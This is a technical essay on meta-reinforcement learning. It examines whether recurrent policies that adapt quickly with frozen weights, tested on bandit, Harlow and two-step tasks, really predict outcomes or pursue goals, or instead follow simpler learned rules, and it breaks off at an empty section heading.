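# Fast adaptation in recurrent policies trained by meta-reinforcement learning, and whether it shows an explicit goal

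## Adaptation, outcome models and goals: the terms of the question

Meta-reinforcement learning trains artificial neural networks to pick up new tasks quickly. Engineers train one network by trial and error on many related tasks, then freeze its connections and give it a new task. If the training worked, the network still gets better at the new task, even though its connections can't change. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues described the method in *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), as did Duan, Schulman and colleagues in *RL²* (2016). Such networks interest psychologists and neuroscientists as well as engineers, because their choices can look like those of an animal that foresees the results of its actions, even though nobody built foresight into them.

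Wang and colleagues showed the effect in a simple experiment. The network played a two-armed bandit, a game in which it chose one of two options on each trial and received a reward of either 1 or 0. The probability of a reward was $p$ for one option and $1-p$ for the other. These probabilities jumped during the 100-trial episodes, often in some episodes and rarely in others, with no signal except the rewards. The researchers tested the trained network with its weights (the strengths of its connections) fixed, and its choices still followed the better option. It missed out on less reward than a standard learning rule set to the best single learning rate for these games. When the researchers fitted that rule to the network's choices, the fitted learning rate was higher in the episodes with frequent jumps.

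*Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* (Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result in a longer game with a simpler network. The better of two sides changed every 60 to 80 trials without a cue. Although its weights stayed fixed throughout each 500-trial session, the trained network kept shifting towards the side that had been rewarded more often in recent trials.

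A network whose weights are fixed can still abandon the left-hand option soon after it stops giving rewards and switch to the right-hand one. This behaviour fits two explanations. The network could represent where the rewards now are, predict a reward there, and go there to get it. Or a run of unrewarded trials could push its activity into a state that produces the output "right", without any such representation or prediction.

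### Agents, rewards and hidden states

Reinforcement learning covers the settings in which a system learns from rewards and has no demonstrations of the right answer. Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, sets out the standard vocabulary. The agent is whatever does the choosing; a bird looking for worms will do, and so will a program. At each step the agent is in some state $s$, takes an action $a$ and receives a number $r$, the reward. Its policy, written $\pi(a|s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one bounded run of this loop, say 100 pulls on the same pair of slot machines. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there on if it keeps to its policy:

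$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\dots \mid s_t=s\,\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of a location also depends on the agent's policy. In one of Jensen's simulations, an agent walks along the edge of a cliff towards a goal, with a reward of 50 for reaching the goal and −100 for falling. The squares beside the cliff, even those close to the goal, have a low value for an agent that moves at random, because it often falls off, but a high value for an agent that takes the best route.

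In these definitions, reward is a number that a training procedure uses to adjust the agent. They don't imply that the agent wants anything, and they leave open whether any of its internal states represents reward. In the bandit networks, reward is also an input. Wang and colleagues fed the last reward and the last action back into the network, and when they removed the reward input in their simpler bandit games, performance fell to chance.

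Those inputs only help a network that can hold on to them. A recurrent network has connections that carry its activity from one step into the next. This carried-over activity is the hidden state, and each step updates it:

$$h_t=f(h_{t-1},\,x_t,\,a_{t-1},\,r_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is whatever the network currently observes. A recurrent policy is a network that picks its actions from the current input and the hidden state together, so that what happened ten trials ago can still affect what it does now. *Adaptive behavior with stable synapses* (2024) illustrates the difference with a task of moving to a target location. With its recurrent connections intact, the trained network headed for the target; with those connections set to zero, it did so only when it was already close.

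A recurrent policy can therefore change its behaviour on two timescales. In outer learning, reward slowly changes the weights over many episodes and tasks. In inner learning, behaviour changes quickly within one episode through changes in the hidden state. Inner learning does not change the weights, so it continues when they are frozen. Duan and colleagues describe meta-training as a slow algorithm that encodes a fast one in the weights.

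### Two ways to value an action

The value of an action, $Q(s,a)$, is the reward an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and carries on from there. Model-free learning keeps a stored number for each action and corrects it after each experience:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[\,r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\,\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, and the learning rate $\alpha$ scales the correction. The term in brackets is a reward prediction error, the difference between what the agent got, including the future reward it now expects, and what it had expected. The stored number summarizes how well the action has turned out, without recording what the action led to.

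Model-based control works the number out at the moment of choice:

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

The term $p(s'|s,a)$ is an outcome model, an internal predictor of what follows an action. The agent weights the value of each possible result by its probability and adds these up. It can expand the last term in the same way to look two or three steps ahead, though the search grows exponentially with depth. In Jensen's simulations, the model-based agent needed less experience than the model-free one but much more computing time per episode.

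The two kinds of agent behave differently when the world changes. Jensen moved the goal to another part of the grid after 40 episodes and put a small penalty where it had been. The model-based agent quickly took the new route, while an agent that relied on values stored from past experience could not. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) explain in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* that an agent with a model can work out at once how a change in one place affects its choices elsewhere, whereas a model-free learner has to experience the consequences, and its corrections spread gradually backwards from each state to the ones before it. People who see a system adapt fast may therefore be tempted to conclude that it has a model.

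The grid experiment slightly favors the model-based agent, because Jensen gave it the new rewards. The experiment shows how quickly an agent can use a model to adapt to a change it already knows about. An agent that hasn't been told about a change needs evidence to discover it, however it then uses that evidence.

In a game with two options the contrast is weaker still. Suppose the stored value of the left option is 0.8 and that of the right is 0.2, and the left stops paying altogether. With a learning rate of 0.1, the left value takes 14 unrewarded trials in a row to fall below the right one. With a rate of 0.5, it takes three. Wang and colleagues compared their network with a standard model-free rule of this kind, whose best learning rate was 0.5. So a learner with no outcome model can switch within a few trials if it learns fast enough, though a little bad luck can then also make it abandon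 a good option. The network did better than this rule, apparently partly because its learning speed varied with the volatility of the episode, but varying a learning rate is not the same as predicting outcomes.

Some methods fall in between, such as the successor representation, which stores how often the agent can expect to visit each state later. It multiplies those expected visits by the current reward in each state, so the values change with the rewards without any search. But the stored visits are those expected under the old policy. In one of Jensen's simulations, a large reward appeared in a corner that the old policy had seldom reached, and the agent kept turning the other way.

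### Goal-directed action and its two tests

Psychologists faced this problem earlier in studies of rats. A rat that presses a lever for food may do so because pressing brings food and it wants the food, or because it has a habit of pressing in that box. *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* (Griffiths, Morris and Balleine, 2014) calls an action goal-directed when it combines knowledge of what the action causes with the value of that outcome. Heyes and Dickinson express much the same idea as a belief criterion and a desire criterion. *GOALIATH*, a theory of goal-directed behaviour, describes their version and suggests that it may involve more theory than necessary.

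Take a hungry rat with two levers. The left lever gives chocolate pellets and the right lever gives grain pellets. Cut down to a single step, the model-based value of a press is

$$Q(\text{press})=\sum_{o}p(o|\text{press})\,u(o)$$

where $o$ ranges over the possible outcomes and $u(o)$ is what each is worth to the rat now. The probability $p$ expresses the contingency, the rule by which the action leads to the outcome. There are two things an experimenter can tamper with, and each of the classic tests tampers with one of them.

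Outcome devaluation changes $u$. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, rats that had pressed levers for grain and chocolate pellets got 60 minutes of free access to one of the two foods in the home cage. They then immediately chose between the levers, and presses earned nothing for the first five minutes. If a rat is sated on chocolate, knows that the left lever delivers chocolate and acts on that knowledge, it will favour the right lever from the start. Other experimenters devalue a food by pairing it with illness, also away from the levers.

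The test has to be unrewarded. If the left lever still delivered chocolate, a model-free learner would also stop pressing it, because it would gradually learn from its presses that the chocolate had become less rewarding. It can't learn this when no food comes. Its stored values for the two levers date from before the meal, and both fall at the same rate as presses go unrewarded. Using two levers also rules out a general loss of hunger or energy as the explanation, since that would reduce pressing on both. Akam and colleagues call devaluation the traditional gold standard for showing that an animal uses a model of specific outcomes, and they equate model-based behaviour with goal-directed behaviour and model-free behaviour with habit.

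Rats can pass this test. *A Theory of Actions and Habits* (2019) recounts Adams and Dickinson's 1981 report that rats pressed a lever less after losing their taste for the pellet they had worked for than after losing their taste for another pellet that had come free. With enough training under suitable conditions, however, rats fail the test and keep pressing even when the outcome has lost its value. While the pellet is still valued, the two kinds of rat might press in ways that look identical to an observer.

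A failed devaluation test is harder to interpret than a passed one. Some experimenters had fed volunteers a snack until they were supposedly sick of it, and had classified those who kept working for the snack as acting from habit. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suspected that many of these people still wanted the food, perhaps for later. They ran a version with 107 students in which one of the rewards turned into a loss of money. Most of the students now behaved in a goal-directed way, and habit-like responding was associated with less effective devaluation. Experimenters therefore need to establish that an outcome's value changed for a system before concluding that the system ignores that value.

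The other classic test, contingency degradation, changes $p$. Griffiths and colleagues describe an experiment by Balleine and Dickinson in which rats pressed a lever for one food and pulled a chain for another. The experimenters then started giving out one of the foods freely, so that it was equally likely to arrive whether or not the rat performed the action for it. The rats performed that action less often but kept up the other. An experimenter can also swap the contingencies, so that the left lever now gives grain and the right one chocolate. *Long-term effects of THC exposure on reward learning and motivated behavior* combines such a swap with devaluation. After five days on the swapped levers, the rats took the devaluation test again, and to pass it they had to use the new pairings.

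Adapting to a change of contingency is weaker evidence for an outcome model when the animal experiences the change. A learner that stores one value for pressing and another for waiting could gradually learn that pressing no longer produces a reward. The bandit network also experiences the change, because it receives a reward signal on every trial after the jump. The game as it stands doesn't allow a devaluation test either. The network receives only a 1 or a 0, not an outcome such as chocolate or grain whose worth an experimenter could lower while leaving everything else unchanged.

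### Three claims about a system that adapts fast

A modest claim about a recurrent policy trained by meta-reinforcement learning is that its choices track the contingencies between actions and rewards. This claim is only about behaviour, and is easily confused with a much stronger one. Researchers can test it by changing the contingencies and observing whether the choices change to match. The evidence for it is good on bandit games.

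A further claim is that the network's activity varies with the contingencies, so that an observer could read them off at least roughly. Some of this must be true of any frozen network that adapts, because the past can affect its choices only through the hidden state. Only measurement can show how much of this information there is and what form it takes. Hattori and colleagues could decode the difference in value between left and right from their network's activity just before each choice. When they silenced 30 per cent of the units at that moment on scattered trials, the choices depended less on past rewards. But model-free learning stores exactly this kind of value, which represents how good an option is rated. Finding it inside a network does not show that the network also predicts what the option leads to.

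The strongest claim is that the network predicts outcomes and uses a represented goal to choose its actions. *The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice* counts an action as goal-directed only if the agent knows what its actions bring about and selects the action using internally generated representations of the outcomes it desires. In a network, a goal representation would be an internal state that stands for a wanted outcome and redirects behaviour when changed.

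The behavioural claim does not entail the claim about goals. In the bandit game, an agent could follow the rule of repeating its last choice after a reward and switching sides after two unrewarded trials in a row. This rule tracks the rewarded option fairly well, and its memory holds a little information about the contingencies, namely the last choice and the number of recent misses. But it does not predict outcomes or represent a desired one. The claim about goals does not entail the behavioural claim either, because an agent that plans carefully with an out-of-date model will adapt badly until the model is updated.

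Fast adaptation can still be evidence for an outcome model or a goal, but how strong that evidence is depends on whether a simpler rule that reward training could plausibly produce would have adapted just as fast. Wang and colleagues faced this difficulty with their own network on the two-step task, a choice game that psychologists designed to distinguish model-based from model-free choice. The network showed the model-based pattern, but they suspected that a model-free process had produced it.

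## How slow reward training produces a fast learner in the hidden state

Reward training adjusts a recurrent policy's weights so that it collects more reward by any method, which need not include predicting what its actions lead to. Two networks could therefore reach the same score on the two-step task even if only one of them has a model of outcomes.

The method grew out of supervised learning. Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell (2001), in *Learning To Learn Using Gradient Descent*, trained a recurrent network on one function after another from the same family, such as quadratic functions with different coefficients. At each step the network received a new input $x$, along with the correct $y$ for the previous input, and had to output the $y$ for the new one. It could use the correct answers to identify the current function. With training it learned each new function faster, and it still learned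 new functions quickly after its weights stopped changing. In 2016, Wang and colleagues and Duan and colleagues each replaced the correct answers with rewards.

### The training loop

Training begins with a task distribution, written $\mathcal{D}$. For a two-armed bandit this is a rule for drawing the two reward probabilities. The loop runs as follows:

1. Draw a task from $\mathcal{D}$ and keep it for the whole episode.
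2. Reset the hidden state, which erases whatever it held about the previous task.
3. Feed the network the current observation, its last action and the reward for that action. The network updates its hidden state and outputs a probability for each possible action. Draw an action from these probabilities, carry it out, and repeat until the episode ends.
4. Adjust the weights a little in the direction that should raise the total reward, and return to step 1.
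5. After thousands of episodes, freeze the weights and run steps 1 to 3 on newly drawn tasks.

The network can keep learning about a task until its hidden state is reset. Duan and colleagues let their agent play several episodes of the same task and reset the hidden state only when the task changed. In their maze game, an agent could search for the target in the first episode and head straight for it in the second.

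At step $t$ the policy can draw on everything that has happened since the reset:

$$\mathcal{H}_t=\big\{(x_i,a_i,r_i)\;:\;0\le i<t\big\}\cup\{x_t\}$$

The network doesn't store this list. It has only the hidden state $h_t$, a summary of fixed size, so its policy is $\pi_\theta(a_t|h_t)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights. Outer learning looks for the weights that maximise the summed reward, averaged over tasks:

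$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{m\sim\mathcal{D}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t\right]$$

Here $m$ is the task and $T$ the length of the episode. In practice both groups also discounted later rewards.

Wang and colleagues used a standard algorithm called advantage actor-critic to climb towards this maximum. The network has two outputs, the action probabilities (the actor) and an estimate $V_\theta(h_t)$ of the reward still to come (the critic). Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) give the details in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, which applies the same method to the brain. The algorithm first compares the reward that followed a choice with the critic's estimate:

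$$R_t=\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\gamma^i r_{t+i}+\gamma^k V_\theta(h_{t+k}),\qquad \delta_t=R_t-V_\theta(h_t)$$

The difference $\delta_t$ is a reward prediction error, a part that dopamine plays in the 2018 theory. The algorithm then reduces a loss with three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_t\left[-\delta_t\log\pi_\theta(a_t|h_t)+\frac{\beta_v}{2}\,\delta_t^2-\beta_e\,\mathrm{Ent}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|h_t)\big)\right]$$

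The first term makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the critic's estimate and less likely if it turned out worse (the algorithm treats $\delta_t$ as a constant here). The second improves the estimate. The third favours policies that spread their choices, as measured by the entropy $\mathrm{Ent}$, so that the network doesn't settle on one option too early. The constants $\beta_v$ and $\beta_e$ weight the last two terms, and in the bandit experiments $\beta_e$ fell from 1 to 0 over training. The critic predicts an amount of reward, but no term in the loss penalises the network for failing to predict which state or object an action leads to.

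The same loss also trains the memory. Suppose a good choice on trial 40 depended on the hidden state retaining information about a reward from trial 35. Backpropagation through time works backwards through the steps in between, so training can adjust the weights that preserved that information. In the two-armed bandit experiments with constant odds, it could work back through the entire 100-trial episode.

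Most of these networks had a single layer of 48 long short-term memory (LSTM) units, a design that makes such traces easier to keep. An ordinary recurrent network has to learn a precise set of weights merely to copy a number from one step to the next. An LSTM unit copies its content $c$ by default and learns when to change it:

$$c_t=f_t\circ c_{t-1}+i_t\circ\tilde{c}_t$$

The candidate $\tilde{c}_t$ is new content computed from the current input and the last output. The gates $f_t$ and $i_t$, numbers between 0 and 1, set how much of the old content stays and how much of the candidate enters. The symbol $\circ$ denotes unit-by-unit multiplication. The hidden state of an LSTM comprises the updated content and the output computed from it, since both carry over to the next step.

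### Why more reward requires inner learning

Suppose one arm gives a reward with probability 0.75 and the other with probability 0.25, and a coin toss before each episode decides which is which. A policy that ignores its history will average 50 rewards per 100 trials, whether it always pulls the same arm or mixes the two in fixed proportions.

A network that repeats its last choice after a reward and switches after a miss picks the better arm three times out of four from the second trial on, and collects about 62 rewards per episode. Even a slight tendency to stay after a reward therefore earns slightly more than none, and outer learning strengthens that tendency. A network that knew the better arm from the start would collect 75 rewards. Outer learning also favors a longer memory, which can close some of the remaining gap, because several past results identify the better arm more reliably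 than one.

Duan and colleagues make the general argument that if different tasks call for different strategies, the agent must act according to its belief about which task it is in, which forces it to integrate everything it has received. This conclusion is a little too strong, because the stay-or-switch rule already captures about half of the available gain while remembering only one choice and one result, which is hardly a belief. The objective implies only that reward can't rise above the level of the best fixed policy unless the history affects the choices. How much of the history a trained network uses, and in what form, depends on the tasks, the architecture and how well the training succeeds.

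The argument also holds only if the task is hidden from the network. If the observation included a light above the better arm, the network could learn to always follow the light and would not need its memory.

The argument also explains why the bandit networks of Wang and colleagues fell to chance without the reward input, even when the arms gave reward with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The training algorithm still used the rewards to adjust the weights, and the network still received its last action and the trial number, but a history without rewards contains no information about which arm is better. According to the 2018 paper, any signal that reliably accompanies reward, such as the taste of juice, could serve in place of a numerical reward input.

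### How well the learned rule plays bandits

In their basic experiment, Wang and colleagues drew the two reward probabilities independently and uniformly between 0 and 1 for each episode. They trained the network on 20,000 episodes of 100 trials and tested it on 300 new ones with frozen weights. They measured its regret, the expected reward lost by pulling the worse arm:

$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\mu^*-\mu_{a_t}\right)$$

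where $\mu^*$ is the reward probability of the better arm and $\mu_{a_t}$ that of the arm chosen on trial $t$.

The network had less regret than two hand-designed methods, Thompson sampling and UCB (upper confidence bound), and more than a third, Gittins indices. Thompson sampling draws a plausible reward probability for each arm, given the evidence so far, and picks the arm with the highest draw. UCB adds a bonus to each arm's average reward, larger for arms it has tried less, and picks the arm with the highest total. Gittins indices score each arm partly on what one might still learn about it, and always choosing the highest score is optimal in an endless game with discounting.

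That result comes from well-tuned networks. The researchers tried 100 random settings of the learning rate and discount factor, picked the five that did best on half of the test episodes, and reported their average on the other half. The network had also trained for two million trials before it could learn a new bandit within a hundred trials, while the hand-designed methods needed no training.

Duan and colleagues used a different recurrent network and training algorithm, and varied the number of arms and the length of the game. The table gives the total reward for some of their settings, averaged over 1,000 games.

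| Pulls | Arms | Random | Thompson sampling | UCB | Gittins | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 500 | 5 | 249.8 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 500 | 50 | 249.6 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The network could match or slightly beat Gittins in short games, since the published methods mostly aim at long-run performance. It fell clearly behind with 50 arms and 500 pulls. To find out why, Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate recorded Gittins play, and it then performed as well as Gittins. So the network could carry out a better learning rule in its hidden state, but slow reward training had not produced it.

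Duan and colleagues also tried random tasks with ten states and five actions, where an action affects the next state as well as the reward. Several of the rival methods estimate a model of the task and compute a good policy from it. After ten short episodes, the network had collected 156.2 points and the best rival, one of these model-based methods, had collected 150.2. After 100 episodes, the best rival led by 1,973.9 to 1,913.7. Duan and colleagues suggest that ten episodes are too few for a good estimate of how such a task works, so an agent does better if it stops exploring sooner, and their training could teach the network this directly. If so, the network could have led early without forming a better model faster.

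Training also fits the inner rule to the task distribution. Wang and colleagues trained some agents on bandits whose two probabilities always summed to 1, so a miss on the left arm was evidence for the right. These agents did better on such linked arms than agents trained on independent arms, and about as well as the Gittins index. But when the arms were independent, relying on the link reduced their reward.

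The trained agent's behavior comes closest to foresight in a bandit task with eleven arms. One of the first ten arms, different in each episode, gave a reward of 5, and the other nine gave 1. The eleventh arm gave between 0.1 and 1, and the amount identified the arm that gave 5. For instance, a reward of 0.2 meant arm 2. An episode lasted five trials. On the first trial, the eleventh arm had an expected reward of 0.55, against 1.4 for any other arm, so it was the worst choice for that trial alone. The agent chose it first and then went to the arm that gave 5. This strategy averages a total reward of 20.55 per episode, whereas trying the ten arms one by one and staying with the 5 once it is found averages 11.

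An agent with an outcome model would behave this way if it predicted that the number would be useful and gave up some reward to get it. But because the eleventh arm was the informative one in every episode, a fixed opening move followed by a ten-entry table matching each possible reward to an arm would produce the same choices. Outer learning could have found that solution, because episodes that opened with the eleventh arm and went on to the right target received more total reward. In that case, the slow comparison of episodes during training settled the trade-off between immediate reward and information, and the frozen network only carries out the result.

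### An inner learning rate that differs from the outer one

In bandits with jumping odds, the network's fitted learning rate was higher when the jumps were frequent, which already suggests that the inner rule isn't a copy of the outer one. Wang and colleagues examined this more closely in the 2018 paper, using a task from an experiment by Behrens and colleagues in which people had learned faster while the odds were volatile than while they were stable. The network trained on 40,000 episodes in which the volatility itself changed from time to time without a cue. It was then tested on 200-trial episodes. In one half of each episode, one option's chance of reward stayed at 25 or 75 per cent. In the other half, it alternated between 20 and 80 per cent every 25 trials.

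The researchers then fitted a simple model-free rule to the network's choices, ten trials at a time, to track its learning rate within an episode. The rate rose in volatile stretches and fell in stable ones, as it had in people. These inner rates were orders of magnitude larger than the outer learning rate, which governs changes to the weights and was set to 0.00005.

The ratio of the outer learning rate to the inner one has no clear meaning, because the outer rate scales a change in the weights and the inner rate scales a change in an estimated value. The way the inner rate varied over time is better evidence. The speed at which the network adjusted its choices rose and fell with the volatility, and only the network's activity can account for this, because the researchers chose the outer rate and no weights changed during the test.

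The learning rate is a number that makes a simple rule fit the network's choices, and it need not be stored anywhere in the network. In the 2016 experiment, the fit improved further when the researchers allowed for occasional choices unrelated to the estimated values, and they concluded that the network wasn't following exactly this rule.

However, the activity of 37 per cent of the units in the hidden state, about 18 of the 48, correlated with whether the odds were currently volatile, even after the researchers accounted for the last reward, the next action and the true reward probability. A unit that kept a running count of recent surprises would also show this correlation, as would a unit that had no influence on the choices.

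### Learning from a single trial

In the bandits, the options stay the same from one episode to the next. A network can have a pathway for "left" and another for "right" built into its weights, and only has to choose between them. In the 1940s the psychologist Harry Harlow gave monkeys a harder problem. He showed a monkey two unfamiliar objects, one of which covered some food. Over several more trials, the food stayed under the same object while the two objects changed places at random. Harlow then brought in two new objects and started again. At first the monkeys took many trials to settle on the right object. After much practice, they chose correctly from the second trial on with any new pair.

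Wang and colleagues rebuilt the task on a simulated screen. The network received the raw pixels and had to turn its view towards a cross in the centre, then towards one of two photographs. Throughout each episode, one photograph was worth 1 point and the other −1. The test used 1,000 photographs that had never appeared in training. Successful networks guessed on the first trial and chose the rewarded photograph on all later ones, even when the first guess had been wrong.

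Many training runs never reached that level. With the best settings found, 43 per cent of runs with two stacked LSTM layers reached ceiling performance, compared with 26 per cent of runs with one layer. In the 2018 version, which used six trials per pair of photographs, 14 of 50 networks succeeded. Part of the difficulty was that, besides learning to learn, a network had to interpret the images and keep its view on the screen. Successful networks typically spent more than 3,000 episodes on these two basic skills, and one needed over 29,000. Still, the same training on the same tasks produced one-shot learners in only some runs, so one can't infer from the training procedure alone that a given network is a one-shot learner.

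Wang and colleagues write that the networks' one-shot learning reflects an implicit understanding of the task's structure. But a network would only need to remember one photograph and whether it was rewarded, then choose it again if it was and avoid it if it wasn't. This is the stay-or-switch rule from the bandit tasks, applied to a picture instead of a side. It requires a good visual memory but no prediction of outcomes.

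For the 2018 paper, the researchers checked for simpler strategies by training the same kind of network on a variant in which the unrewarded photograph was new on every trial. The network did equally well, but it could have done so by preferring familiar pictures, since only the rewarded photograph was familiar from the second trial on. That preference would not be enough in an earlier variant, where one photograph returned on every trial and was the one to choose in some episodes and the one to avoid in others. Networks of this type learned that variant too, which requires connecting a particular picture with its reward. Because both checks used newly trained networks, they show what such networks can learn, but not which strategy the original networks used.

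Wang and colleagues point to a similar effect in a navigation experiment by Mirowski and colleagues. A goal was hidden in one of four alcoves of a maze and moved with each new episode. A trained recurrent agent took about 100 steps to first find the goal and about 30 steps on each return. An agent without recurrent connections, which could use only the current image, showed no such improvement.

### The recipe in 2026

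Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, describe RL², Duan and colleagues' version of this procedure, as the earliest and simplest algorithm of its kind and the usual baseline for later ones. On several harder benchmarks with simulated bodies and robot arms, its performance rose a little at the start of training and then hardly improved. Hoppmann and Scholz attribute this to weak generalisation, probably because one small network has to contain the strategies for every task in the distribution. They also report that recurrent agents are very sensitive to details such as their initial weights and the length of history they have to cover.

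Later systems keep the outer loop and replace the part that carries the inner state. Several, such as TrMRL and AMAGO, use transformers, the type of network behind large language models. A transformer keeps the earlier steps available and weighs them afresh for each choice, so it doesn't have to compress them into a hidden state, but the computation required grows with the square of the number of steps. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, a large transformer-based system, adapts to unfamiliar tasks in a simulated 3D world about as fast as people do. It is less useful for judging whether reward training alone produces an outcome model, because its designers included a component that predicts future rewards and transitions.

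Najar, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *METTA*, go back to a recurrent design with a richer memory. The inputs are those of RL²: the state, the last action, the last reward and a signal that marks the end of an episode. But the hidden state now consists of the weights $M$ of a small model inside the network, which takes a step of gradient descent each time an input arrives:

$$M_t=M_{t-1}-\eta_t\nabla_M\,\ell(M_{t-1};k_t,v_t)$$

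Here $k_t$ and $v_t$ are two transformed copies of the current input, $\eta_t$ is a learned step size, and the loss $\ell$ measures how badly the small model predicts $v_t$ from $k_t$. The small model predicts one version of the present input from another and nothing about what an action will lead to, so it is not an outcome model. Weights and activity are harder to distinguish in this system because the outer weights stay frozen at test time while the inner ones change at every step. Anyone who says such a system adapts "with frozen weights" therefore has to specify which weights.

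Najar and colleagues also switched the inner updates off to see when they mattered. In a maze where the agent received a reward only at the goal, success fell sharply. In robot-arm tasks where the agent could observe the goal's position and only had to recognise the type of task, switching the updates off made little difference. In a pushing task with a hidden goal, the agent did much worse in the first episode without the updates. It improved as it accumulated information from earlier episodes, but after 25 episodes it had still not caught up with the agent that used them.

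## The two-step task: choices that look planned, and simpler rules that also produce them

In a bandit game, the reward directly follows the choice, so a network has only the reward to predict. In the two-step task, the first choice instead leads to one of two places, and the place determines the chance of a reward. A system can then learn where each action leads separately from how likely each place is to give a reward, and its choices may reveal whether it combines the two.

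### What a planner does after a rare transition

Daw, Gershman and colleagues designed the task for people in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011). Their 17 volunteers each played 201 trials in a brain scanner. A trial began with a choice between two options marked with Tibetan characters. Each option led to its own coloured screen 70 per cent of the time (a common transition) and to the other option's screen 30 per cent of the time (a rare transition). On that screen, the volunteer chose between two more options and either won money or didn't. The transition probabilities never changed, but each of the four second-stage options had a chance of winning that drifted slowly between 25 and 75 per cent, so the volunteers had to keep learning.

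In the first stage, action A usually leads to state a, and action B usually leads to state b. Suppose a player chooses A, lands in b through a rare transition, and wins a reward. A model-free learner raises its value for A, because A came before the reward, and becomes more likely to choose A again. A model-based learner, or planner, raises its value for b and becomes more likely to switch to B, because B usually leads there.

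Daw and colleagues therefore computed the stay probability, which is how often a player repeats the first choice on the next trial, for each combination of reward and transition.

| After choosing A | Model-free learner leans towards | Planner leans towards |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition to a, reward | A (stay) | A (stay) |
| Common transition to a, no reward | B (switch) | B (switch) |
| Rare transition to b, reward | A (stay) | B (switch) |
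| Rare transition to b, no reward | B (switch) | A (stay) |

The model-free column depends only on the reward. In the planner's column, the effect of the reward reverses after a rare transition, which is a statistical interaction between reward and transition.

The volunteers' choices showed both patterns. Rewards made them more likely to repeat their first-stage choice, but less so after rare transitions. When Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two learners to each person's choices, the median weights were 61 per cent model-free and 39 per cent model-based. Activity in the ventral striatum, a brain region that researchers had linked to model-free prediction errors, also reflected both kinds of value. The model-based share of the signal was larger in people whose choices were more model-based.

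*Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* (Morris and Cushman, 2019) explains why even the model-free part of this result is open to dispute. Dezfouli and Balleine argued that a planner might choose a whole sequence in advance, such as "left, then left again", and carry it out without attending to the screen in between. If the sequence won, the planner would repeat it regardless of the transition, and so would look model-free. Morris and Cushman replaced the win-or-nothing outcome with scores from −5 to 5, which removes this ambiguity, and found evidence that people use both model-free values and planned sequences.

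Daw and colleagues present the drifting rewards as an extension of outcome devaluation, since each change in the reward at a place slightly changes the worth of an outcome. But unlike a devaluation test, the task continues to give rewards for hundreds of trials, so a subject can learn which choice tends to be rewarded after which events. A person who plays 201 trials and has had the rules explained has little opportunity to learn this, whereas a network in meta-reinforcement learning may play a million trials.

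### The network's choices

In 2016, Wang and colleagues gave their recurrent network a version of the two-step task without the second choice, so the reward depended only on the place reached. Action A led to place a with probability 0.75 and to place b with probability 0.25, and action B did the reverse. One place gave a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The better place was picked at random for each ten-trial episode, while the transition probabilities were the same in every episode. Which place was better was therefore a latent state, meaning that the network couldn't observe it and had to infer it.

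The action that usually leads to the better place earns $0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=0.70$ rewards per trial, and the other earns 0.30. Take a model-free learner and a planner that both start with values of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.5. They choose A, arrive in b and receive a reward. The model-free learner's value for A rises to 0.75 while its value for B stays at 0.5, so it prefers A. The planner's value for b rises to 0.75, and it then computes

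$$Q(A)=0.75\times0.5+0.25\times0.75=0.5625$$

$$Q(B)=0.25\times0.5+0.75\times0.75=0.6875$$

and prefers B.

With its weights frozen, the network produced the pattern of choices expected of a planner, which Wang and colleagues describe as perfectly model-based. Without the reward input, it performed at chance. On the usual reading of the task, model-free training had produced model-based control. Wang and colleagues called this surprising but added that other interpretations were possible, citing the 2015 paper by Akam and colleagues.

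The expected rewards make this pattern less surprising. When the first trial of an episode ends with a reward in b, the probability that b is the better place is 0.9. On the next trial, a network that returns to A will average 0.34 rewards, while one that switches to B will average 0.66. Over thousands of episodes, outer learning therefore favours weights that switch after a rewarded rare transition, whether or not the network predicts where B leads.

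Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2018 with transition probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The two places still gave a reward with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, but these probabilities now had a 2.5 per cent chance of swapping before every trial. Eight networks that differed only in their random starting points each trained on 10,000 episodes of 100 trials. When tested with frozen weights on 300 more episodes, all eight showed the planner's pattern. Rats had shown the same pattern in an experiment by Miller and colleagues, whose design Wang and colleagues copied.

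In the 2018 paper, the researchers also analysed how the events of each of the last five trials affected the next choice, and the networks again resembled the rats. They then computed one of the eight networks' reward prediction errors over 30 episodes, using its own estimates of future reward, and ran a planner and a standard model-free learner through the same trials to compute theirs. The planner's errors accounted for 89 per cent of the variance in the network's errors ($r^2=0.89$). Because the planner's and the model-free learner's errors overlap somewhat, the researchers removed the shared part from the model-free errors. The remainder accounted for practically none of the variance in the network's errors ($r^2=5.8\times10^{-7}$).

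The network had no detectable model-free component in its inner learning, although a model-free algorithm had trained it. In Daw and colleagues' volunteers, by contrast, both choices and brain signals reflected a mix of model-based and model-free learning.

### When planning pays

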